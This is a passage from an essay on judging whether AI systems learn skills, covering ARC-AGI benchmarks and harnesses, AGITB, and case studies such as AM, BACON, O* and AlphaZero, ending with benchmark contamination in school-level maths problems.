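Chollet published such a test, ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes its puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Solving the puzzles requires only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children usually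 have before the age of four. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Limiting the priors that a puzzle needs does not stop contestants from building others into their programs. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of operations its designers had written by hand. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), and similar programs dominated for three more years. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation in 2024, and it now runs the tests. In that year's competition, entrants reached 53.5% with networks that kept adjusting their parameters while working on each puzzle.

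At the other extreme, Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu built CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no training before the test. It starts from random values for each puzzle and learns from that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the public evaluation set, roughly matching the 2020 winner's score without the winner's library of operations, so Chollet's formula would rate the two systems very differently.

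ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes, compared with thirty seconds for those in the original test. The best competition entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%. Large commercial models had also reached that level. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original test and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

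These scores may overstate how much the large models learn from each puzzle. ARC-AGI stores colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the same colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data in training, though they could not tell how much this helped or whether it was intentional.

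The private puzzles can lose their novelty even if they stay secret. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. A new puzzle will then resemble something the model has practised. In Chollet's terms, the model's priors have increased and the generalisation difficulty has fallen, but the test score does not show either change.

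### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player turns a container and uses it to apply paint until they have reproduced a pattern in the corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

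Legg and Hutter warned that a test that guides an animal only by reward does not separate solving the task from working out what the task is. ARC-AGI-3 combines the two on purpose, because the ARC Prize Foundation regards setting goals as part of intelligence, along with exploring, modelling and planning.

The designers used no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go" in the games. To check for novelty, they counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though some introductory levels are easier.

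The foundation tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Its technical report gives 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

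The foundation scores each level by dividing the median number of actions among the people who completed it by the number the AI system used, then squaring the result. If the median is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for the level and one that needs 100 gets 1%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, exploratory moves therefore lower the score sharply. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a system from making up for failed levels by completing others in very few actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

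At the launch, the foundation announced that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this kind of comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to produce the result. The complaint is partly fair. The 100% means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, people completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried one of the hardest did.

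This weakens the claim about how far machines were behind ordinary people, but a machine's high score is no less significant, because a system that matches the median successful player on every level has done better than most people in the study.

### From under 1% to 100%

The best model in the launch results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of their play to find out why. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often identified what a control did but failed to work out the rule of the game. They also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and then wasted moves following the wrong rules.

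In one case, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the second required pushing and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. A judge who saw only the first level would have thought the model had learned the game.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the foundation credited Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning and observed the model writing out equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all above 97% on the foundation's results page.

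Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, did not make this jump. It scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring rules from a few finished examples and still be poor at discovering them by acting.

### What the two harness figures measure

A harness can contain its designer's knowledge of the games, so the foundation originally intended to use no harness for its official scores. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. These results showed that the model could play through the existing interface if someone supplied a suitable strategy, but that such help might not carry over to other games.

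The two harnesses in use since September contain no strategies for the games. They differ in what the model can remember:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each action the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down, and loses the rest of its reasoning.
- The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's own developer offers to customers. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the older parts of a long session.

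OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The model scored 38.3% overall in OpenAI's run, which also condensed older context. The foundation's official score of 7.8% came from a separate test, so the difference between the scores does not measure the effect of the settings alone.

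Chollet partly accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told OpenAI that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair if testers report them along with the cost. From September the foundation published both figures.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
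|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. Faisal gives the model's Standard score as 81.2%, so the higher figure presumably comes from the adapter.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness, so the memory features clearly made a large difference.

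TNW's headline goes too far, though. The adapter stores and condenses the conversation but doesn't supply the rules of a game, such as that a click pushes a block, so the model still had to discover them. Human players could also remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter is arguably the fairer condition for comparing learning in people and machines. The Standard harness tests the narrower ability to choose what to write down and then learn from those notes. It is better for comparing different companies' models.

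The Standard harness also lets a judge examine more, because the notes are visible. Astra invented a shorthand for them. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. With the adapter, much of what the model keeps from one move to the next is hidden from outside testers.

### Whether a perfect score proves AGI

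The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this better than human parity by the test's own measure, but declines to call Astra AGI. It notes that the foundation said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

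This is consistent with the definition, because "any skill" covers far more than puzzle games. An AGI should be able to pass ARC-AGI-3, but a system that passes is not necessarily an AGI. The definition also justified the foundation's confidence in the spring that AGI had not arrived, because a system is not an AGI if there is even one kind of skill that people can learn and it cannot.

Tufa Labs won the competition's ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% on a private set of games that the foundation shares with only a few trusted partners. Entries run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, and teams may build them specifically for these games. If a small, specialized system can score that high, a high score alone is weak evidence of general intelligence, though it is stronger evidence when nobody prepared the model for the test.

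It is hard to establish whether developers prepared the large models for the test. The foundation tests them on a "semi-private" set of 55 games and bars their developers from keeping the data, but it acknowledges that some may leak. Developers could also train on imitations of the games, as they may have done with ARC-AGI-2. The hidden games were meant to be much harder than the public ones and very different from them. Yet ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as the harder set, so it is unclear how much practice would help on the hidden ones.

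A more serious problem is that the definition has no pass mark. However many tests a system passes, some skills will remain untested. In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This rule is easier to apply, but the result depends on how long and how cleverly people look for such tasks.

The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit Chollet's rule. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 and use it to test invention, with tasks that require new ideas, which most people find hard to come up with. If ordinary people also fail these tasks, a machine's failure will not show that it falls short of AGI under that rule. The foundation would again have to show, by testing human players, that the tasks are easy for people.

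Whether a system meets the other half of the definition, "as efficiently as a human can", depends on what one counts. Astra used fewer actions than people, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed. The count of actions also starts when a player first meets a game, so it leaves out the vast amount of text on which developers trained the model and an adult player's decades of experience. Chollet's formula would include both as priors wherever they helped, but nobody has measured them. The results therefore show that Astra learns these games in fewer moves than people, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person by his full definition.

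The foundation has also said that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. The best score there so far is 81.2%, so no current model meets that requirement, though a critic could reply that it penalises models for a kind of forgetting that no human player experienced.

### Starting from nothing

A test can deal with the uncounted training by forbidding it. Matej Šprogar of the University of Maribor does this in the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB). The model receives a stream of ten-bit signals and has to predict the next one (Šprogar, 2026, *AGITB*). It receives no information about what the bits represent, which might be pixels or bands of sound. The model updates itself after every signal, and it counts as having learned a sequence when it can reproduce the whole sequence unaided.

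AGITB has twelve requirements, which Šprogar calls axioms, with an automated test for each. The first, "uninformed start", requires every copy of a model to begin in the same state, with no knowledge of its surroundings beyond what its architecture needs to learn. A finished language model cannot take the tests with its trained parameters, because they contain such knowledge.

A model has to pass all twelve tests, each of them 5,000 times, and receives no score. Most of the tests compare copies of the model with one another rather than with people. Šprogar reports that no current system he evaluated passes. He thinks the tests identify abilities a system needs before it can become more general, but he does not regard a pass as proof of AGI because they do not cover reasoning or language.

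One objection to AGITB is that it excludes systems because of how they learned, regardless of what they can learn now. Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, and it is odd to disregard this because Astra learned other things first. People also rely on earlier learning for most of what they learn. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities rather than processes would rule out any requirement about how a system learned.

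Šprogar could reply that a blank start is the only sure way to separate learning from recall, and that a system able to adapt to any environment should not need a head start. This is a good reason to run the test, but not to make passing it a condition of AGI. He holds that biological brains meet the requirements, but that claim is untested because nobody can reset a brain to its initial state or compare identical copies of one. Brains also have a great deal of evolved structure before their first experience. AGITB permits such structure as "architectural biases", but Šprogar acknowledges that an outside tester cannot fully verify that a machine's architecture contains nothing more.

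Requiring a system to start with no knowledge would make a test of mathematical ability stricter than anything we ask of people. Mathematicians learn to read and count before they learn algebra, and they get most of their algebra from books. Chollet's approach is more useful here because it lets a system keep what it learned earlier and counts that knowledge as a prior. The judge then has to find out how much of the system's mathematics was there at the start, and who or what put it there.

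## Finding out what was built in and what was learned

To find out where a system's mathematics came from, a judge can start with an inventory of everything that people supplied. It needs eight entries:

- starting concepts: the definitions, facts and rules of thumb that the system has before it learns anything
- architecture: the layout of the network or program, including any part shaped to fit the domain
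- encoding of inputs: the form in which a problem reaches the system
- training data: the examples people chose and the order in which they presented them
- reward: whatever marks an attempt as good or bad during training
- search: any procedure for trying out many possibilities, and its rules about what to try first
- verifier: anything that can confirm an answer while the system is still working on it
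- tools: calculators, search engines and other programs that the system can call.

Training data and reward are experience, not priors, but they belong in an inventory of what the developers supplied because a well-planned sequence of training tasks can provide as much of the solution as a built-in rule.

For each entry, the judge should ask whether the designers would have included that part in a system built for some other purpose. A part's description is a poor guide, since a designer can write a general-sounding rule with one result in mind. It is better to remove the part and rerun the system, or to keep it and try the system on another domain.

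### How AM got from sets to numbers

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote a program that seemed to rediscover number theory from almost nothing. The program, described in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), began with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what to explore. It had no concept of number or proof, yet it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

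Each concept in AM was a record with about 25 slots, for such things as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most of the slots were empty. AM repeatedly picked the most promising task from a list, such as "fill in examples of sets", and applied the heuristics that bore on it. Some heuristics created new concepts, which had empty slots of their own. In the run that Lenat lists task by task, numbers appeared like this:

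1. AM looked for examples of Equal and found very few, because two structures picked at random are hardly ever equal. One of its heuristics recommends weakening a test that nearly always fails.
2. It weakened Equal in several ways. One of the results was "Same-size", which is true of any two structures with the same number of members.
3. It applied Canonize, one of its starting operations, to Equal and Same-size. Canonize takes a strict test and a weaker one and looks for a standard form in which things that pass the weaker test become identical. Here it replaced every member of a structure with the symbol T, so that three apples and three chairs would both become a bag of three Ts.
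4. It restricted its old operations to these bags. Emptying one bag into another is addition, and taking the contents of one out of another is subtraction.

AM later inverted multiplication to find divisors, then sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes.

Lenat chose starting concepts for AM that he thought a four-year-old would have. They excluded arithmetic but included Canonize, an operation for constructing standard forms, which few four-year-olds have. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found that AM used Canonize only once, to get from bags to numbers. The operation could recognise only a handful of ways of grouping lists and could do nothing further with what it had produced, so in practice it served only to make numbers, despite its general-sounding name.

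The heuristics raise a similar doubt. Lenat suggests collecting them by working backwards from many discoveries, for instance from primes to divisors and from divisors to multiplication, and noting the rule of thumb that would justify each step. He calls heuristics "compiled hindsight" in a later paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*. Rules that people extracted from the history of mathematics will tend to lead back to the mathematics they came from.

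The inventory also has to include what the user contributed. AM's methods for finding square roots and divisors were very slow, so it prompted the user for better ones. The user also supplied many of the names, including "Numbers", and some of the names added meaning. AM found that it could always write an even number as a sum of primes, and the user called this "Goldbach's conjecture". But the real conjecture, which is famously hard, says that two primes are enough for every even number above 2. Without that limit the statement is trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s. One of Lenat's footnotes does mention sums of two primes, so the summary of the run may be careless. Either way, a reader who saw only the name would give AM more credit than the listed result deserves.

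Some evidence favours AM. It came up with several notions that were new to Lenat, so he can't have written those results into it. He also tried the second kind of check, adding about two dozen concepts from plane geometry, and reports that AM was almost as productive there. The heuristics were evidently useful beyond numbers, although he had to write the geometric concepts by hand too.

### Why nobody could say what made AM work

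Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, objected that Lenat's techniques remained obscure despite the program's impressive performance. He had presented AM as a simple loop around a set of explicit rules. But some of the published rules depended on terms he never defined, such as two expressions being "structurally similar", so many of AM's discoveries might have come from procedures that nobody had described. In their introduction, reprinted in Partridge (1990), Ritchie and Hanna criticize written theories that do not match the program in detail but gain credibility because the program runs. Lenat conceded that he had coded some rules together in large lumps, so in one sense AM had about 150 rules rather than 243, but he maintained that the loop was as simple as he had said.

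In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown drew attention to how AM represented its concepts, which hardly looks like mathematical knowledge. Each concept was a short Lisp program, and AM could make new concepts by making small changes to old ones. In Lisp, you can define two lists as equal if their first elements match and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition about first elements leaves a test that is true whenever the lists have the same length. Deleting the other condition leaves a test of whether the first elements match. AM produced both tests when it weakened Equal. A single deletion is enough to get from lists to the idea of number because Lisp is already so close to mathematics.

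Lenat learned how much this mattered when he moved the method to another domain. EURISKO, the successor to AM, was supposed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the kinds of edit that had turned useful mathematical concepts into other useful ones almost always turned useful heuristics into useless ones. Lisp had happened to suit AM's concepts, but for heuristics he had to design a new language that spread each one over dozens of slots before small changes usually gave meaningful results.

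The Lisp explanation is plausible, but Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations that Lenat and his co-authors had given over the years for AM's successes and failures, and complained that none had been tested in a rigorous experiment. Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for making concepts simply generated a space full of interesting mathematics, so that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had written operations that reached addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without changing the internal code of the starting concepts.

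On any of these accounts, people supplied the part that contributed most to AM's results. Removing the parts one at a time would have shown which part that was, and AM's reputation suffered because nobody did this thoroughly.

### Data that already contain the answer

A program can have very little built-in knowledge and still get most of the solution from the form of its inputs. BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others, used a few simple heuristics to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. If something stayed constant, it reported that as a law.

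Suppose BACON gets the average distance of three planets from the sun, D, and the time each takes to go round it, P, in convenient units:

| D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

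David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter criticised the example in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). BACON received only the two quantities that appear in the law, whereas Kepler had to work out which of many quantities to compare. An astronomer sees only a planet's changing position in the night sky, and needs a sun-centred theory to turn those positions into the distances from the sun in the table's first column. Chalmers and colleagues argued that finding the right representation of a problem is a large part of thinking, and that people had done this part for BACON.

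Saying that BACON discovered Kepler's law overstates what it did. The program found a formula relating two columns of numbers after people had chosen the columns. Its heuristics may still be useful despite this objection, because scientists sometimes have a clean table and no formula.

### Arithmetic from a lesson plan

O*, the system Strannegård, Nizamani and Persson describe in *A General System for Learning and Reasoning in Symbolic Domains*, has a better claim to have learned its arithmetic. It starts with an empty theory and no concepts, and receives small batches of examples, each with a positive or negative value. After each batch it adds at most three new rules to its theory. It chooses the rules that best fit the examples and, among those that fit equally well, the shortest, which is a computable form of Occam's razor.

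O* learns that x + 0 = x from the example 1 + 0 = 1 and the counterexample 1 + 1 = 1. Without the counterexample, it would have concluded that x + y = x. It learns that x + y = y + x for any terms from the single example 0 + 1 = 1 + 0. After more lessons of this kind, it can work out 67 × 8, which it has not seen before. It multiplies 6 and 7 by 8 to get 48 and 56, carries the 5, and reaches 536. It can also continue the sequence 8, 11, 14, because it finds the rule that each term is 3 more than the last.

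Strannegård told the University of Gothenburg's *Artificial intelligence that imitates children's learning* that the program can learn basic arithmetic, logic and grammar "without any pre-existing knowledge". This is true of arithmetic facts, since O* starts without even knowing that 2 is a digit. But other entries in its inventory are far from empty:

- Search: O* has four built-in ways of making rules. They are recombining parts of known terms, replacing constants with variables, defining something in terms of an earlier case of itself, and memorising an example. Filters discard unpromising rules, such as those with a variable on the right that does not occur on the left.
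- Architecture: limits on memory keep the search manageable. In the arithmetic example, no expression may have more than eight parts and no calculation more than ten steps.
- Encoding: each example arrives with a label such as "Type" or "Equal", and a special symbol joins digits into numbers.
- Training data: people chose the lessons, put them in order and added counterexamples where O* would otherwise have gone wrong.

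O* learned x + y = y + x from a single example because its designers had made it prefer variables to constants. Without that preference, it could have memorised 0 + 1 = 1 + 0, which is no longer than the general rule. The same preference would let it wrongly conclude that x + y = x if it had seen no counterexample. Generalising this broadly works well in mathematics because mathematics has many short general laws.

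Still, none of the four operations contains any arithmetic, and Strannegård and colleagues apply the same formalism to logic. O* therefore learned arithmetic in roughly the sense that a child does with a good teacher, and a fair description of the result would mention the teacher's role.

### Taking the human knowledge out

Google DeepMind's board game programs come close to an ideal experiment, because each one worked without something its predecessor had.

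| System | Human games in training | Rules available for planning ahead | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | yes | yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | no | yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | no | yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | no | no | Go, chess, shogi, Atari video games |

AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, which showed that a program could reach this level without learning from human games.

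AlphaZero used the same method for three games. Its developers gave it the rules but didn't specify that a queen is worth more than a knight, and researchers later found familiar chess concepts inside its network. Its successor, MuZero, had no access to the rules when planning ahead. It tried out moves in a learned model of how the game unfolds, and it matched AlphaZero's strength.

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed such descriptions in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in a method for searching the tree of possible moves and a kind of network suited to patterns on a grid. Even MuZero kept the tree search, and the environment supplied the legal moves in the current position and the winner of the game.

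Marcus was right about what was built into AlphaZero, and "blank slate" was a poor description. But its tree search contains no advice about chess, and it worked for several very different games, whereas Lenat's Canonize did one job in one domain. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, but it can still be said to have learned the game, since a person who has just read the rules cannot yet play well. The sequence of DeepMind programs is persuasive evidence of learning because DeepMind removed the human games and the score did not fall. Lenat's thesis has a few similar experiments, but none as decisive.

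Games have an advantage over mathematics because their rules determine who won, which provides a perfect verifier without extra work. In mathematics, people have to supply the verifier. AlphaProof, for example, trained using Lean to check its proofs, while AlphaGeometry relied on a deduction engine that engineers had written.

### The parable of artificial addition

Before language models, some AI researchers doubted that training on examples or text could ever produce real mathematical ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a well-known expression of this doubt. In it, people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Experts have typed a huge table of addition facts into their calculators, but only for numbers up to a hundred, so entering "two hundred plus two hundred" gives an error.

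The experts suggest many improvements, but none of them tries to find out what addition is. Some want to store more facts. Others want a machine that learns from watching apples, one that can "get the knowledge by exploring the Web", or a neural network that they can train to add without understanding how it does so. Still others propose to imitate evolution, scan a brain or wait for faster computers.

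Yudkowsky compares the calculators to tape recorders. They play back knowledge that came from outside, by a process they cannot reproduce, so they fail when asked for a fact that nobody stored. The stored table for addition modulo 113 failed for the same reason. His target was AI that stores common sense as a list of statements, and his argument against it is strong. He adds that a real computer succeeds because it treats a number as an ordered structure of 32 bits rather than an unanalysed label, so one procedure works for every number of that size.

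He also concluded that clever ways of getting around ignorance of a problem don't work. He expected the machine that downloads arithmetic from the internet to fail like the rest, but GPT-3 learned to add. OpenAI trained it mostly on web text, and nobody gave it a procedure for addition. Tom Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in their test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. They searched its training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so it was not just repeating memorized answers.

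In 2020, a defender of the parable could fairly point out that GPT-3 solved only about a tenth of five-digit problems, a failure rather like the calculator's range error. But later models do far better, and even the 62-parameter adder learned to handle ten digits. A better defence is that AI did need an insight, but about learning rather than addition. Researchers had to find an architecture and a training method that could discover a procedure from examples, but they did not need to know the procedure in advance.

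The parable still raises a good question for judging a claim, which is whether the system can produce answers that nobody supplied. But it rests on the mistaken assumption that a system which gets its knowledge from text can only repeat it. A judge should list web text, including the textbook explanations of addition it contains, in the inventory as training data, not as a built-in module.

### Whether built-in structure disqualifies a system

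Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for building in as little as possible. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field built their own understanding of the domain into their programs, which helped at first. General methods of search and learning later overtook those programs by using more computing power. Sutton concludes that we should build in only methods for making discoveries, rather than what we have already discovered.

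Marcus thinks this leaves out too much. In his 2018 paper he proposed that an intelligent system may need innate ways of representing objects, sets, places and causes, and of applying an operation to any value of a variable. O* is a small example of why the last helps. Its built-in variables let it go from a single sum to a law about all sums. The network in *Too Big to Think*, which learned from single-digit sums, got none of the larger ones right.

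Developments since 2019 have mostly favoured Sutton's approach, although every successful system still has a human-designed architecture. Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks have convolution built in, which applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in an image. Marcus and Sutton were asking how to build a capable machine, whereas a judge has to decide whether an existing machine learned a particular skill. A system built to Marcus's specification could pass a learned-competence test in algebra, as long as the specification did not include algebra.

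People would fail a test that banned all priors, because infants seem to have a sense of number. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and then let them see her put a second doll behind the screen (*Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants*, 1992). When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two, as if they had expected two. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12.

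Some psychologists reply that infants may respond to the total area or outline of what they see rather than to number. Véronique Izard and colleagues (2009) made this explanation less likely by testing newborns with both sounds and pictures. The babies were a few days old, too young to have been taught to match the two by number. They heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables and looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects.

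Researchers still disagree about how much of human ability is innate. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that nearly all mental skills are learned, and cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex and could support sight, though not as well as the normal region. Even on this view, people start with a rough architecture, a reward system and a few simple circuits. The essay also concedes that one can always "smuggle in arbitrary innate functionality via the prior", and this is true of machines as well.

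Whether a prior disqualifies a system therefore depends on what the prior contains. An infant that can tell 8 items from 16 still has nearly all of arithmetic to learn. A system that starts with concepts of objects, sets and rough quantity should get full credit for learning algebra, but one with a hand-written equation solver should get no credit for the equations the solver handles. In cases between these extremes, the judge should exclude what the prior already covers and describe what the system learned, as in "learned chess strategy, given the rules" or "learned arithmetic from ordered lessons, given a way of forming general rules".

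### A rule for calculators and other tools

An engineer who multiplies two six-digit numbers with a calculator could do it on paper in a few minutes, so we don't conclude that the engineer never learned arithmetic. This suggests that an AI system taking a test of learned competence should be allowed to use a tool only for work it has shown it can do without the tool.

Suppose the test consists of physics problems that require a lot of multiplication. The judge first turns off the system's calculator and gives it a sample of multiplications of the same size, with as much room for written working as it needs. If the system does them reliably, the calculator only saves time and can stay on for the rest of the test. If it fails, the judge can either keep the calculator off throughout, or report a score for "model plus calculator" without claiming that the model learned to multiply.

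The rule needs some adjustment for other tools:

- Notes and scratch paper are allowed, because they contain nothing that the system did not put there.
- A Python interpreter counts as a calculator and as anything else in its libraries. A short command can call an algebra package that took experts years to write, so the judge should read the log of what the system ran.
- A search engine stays off, since it may return the answer itself.
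- If the system uses a proof checker while it works, the judge should also test whether it can find the errors in faulty proofs unaided.

A verifier that developers used only in training goes in the inventory under reward. It does not count against the system in the test, just as having had a teacher mark their homework does not count against a student in an exam.

An outside judge cannot apply the rule to a module hidden in the system, so the developer has to disclose the inventory or let an auditor inspect it. If the developer refuses, the judge can still certify how well the system does mathematics, but not that it learned to do it.

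## Measuring mathematical competence on unseen problems

After listing what people built into a system, a judge measures how well it performs in the chosen domain. Researchers usually choose mathematics because its answers are easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 17 × 23 is 391, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof too long for anyone to read. Mathematics also has no upper limit on difficulty, so a judge can begin with sums for seven-year-olds and go on to problems that no mathematician has solved.

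Mathematics is also unusually convenient for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check. Developers can train a model on millions of problems, using a short program to grade its answers. A model may therefore be much better at mathematics than at subjects where nobody can write such a program.

### Old problems in new versions

A system can practice on similar problems before a test, but having seen the test itself undermines its score. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It happens easily because people post many exam questions with worked solutions online, and developers train on much of the web. Developers can search for and delete exact copies, but they can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation.

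The simplest remedy is to write new problems. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems at primary-school level, and within three years the best models were answering more than 90% of its test questions correctly. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, and compared models' scores on the two sets in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new set. These tended to be the models that assigned the highest probability to the exact wording of the old problems, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. Contamination had inflated some scores, but most of the measured skill carried over to the new problems, and the strongest models lost almost nothing.

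Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 of the problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these than on the originals, although both required the same reasoning. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to some problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Scores fell by up to 65% on such problems.

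Changing the numbers in a problem and adding an irrelevant detail test different weaknesses. A model that fails when only the numbers change has probably relied on memory. A model that subtracts the small kiwis from the total, even though their size is irrelevant, may be able to do the arithmetic but tend to use every number in the problem, as schoolchildren also do.

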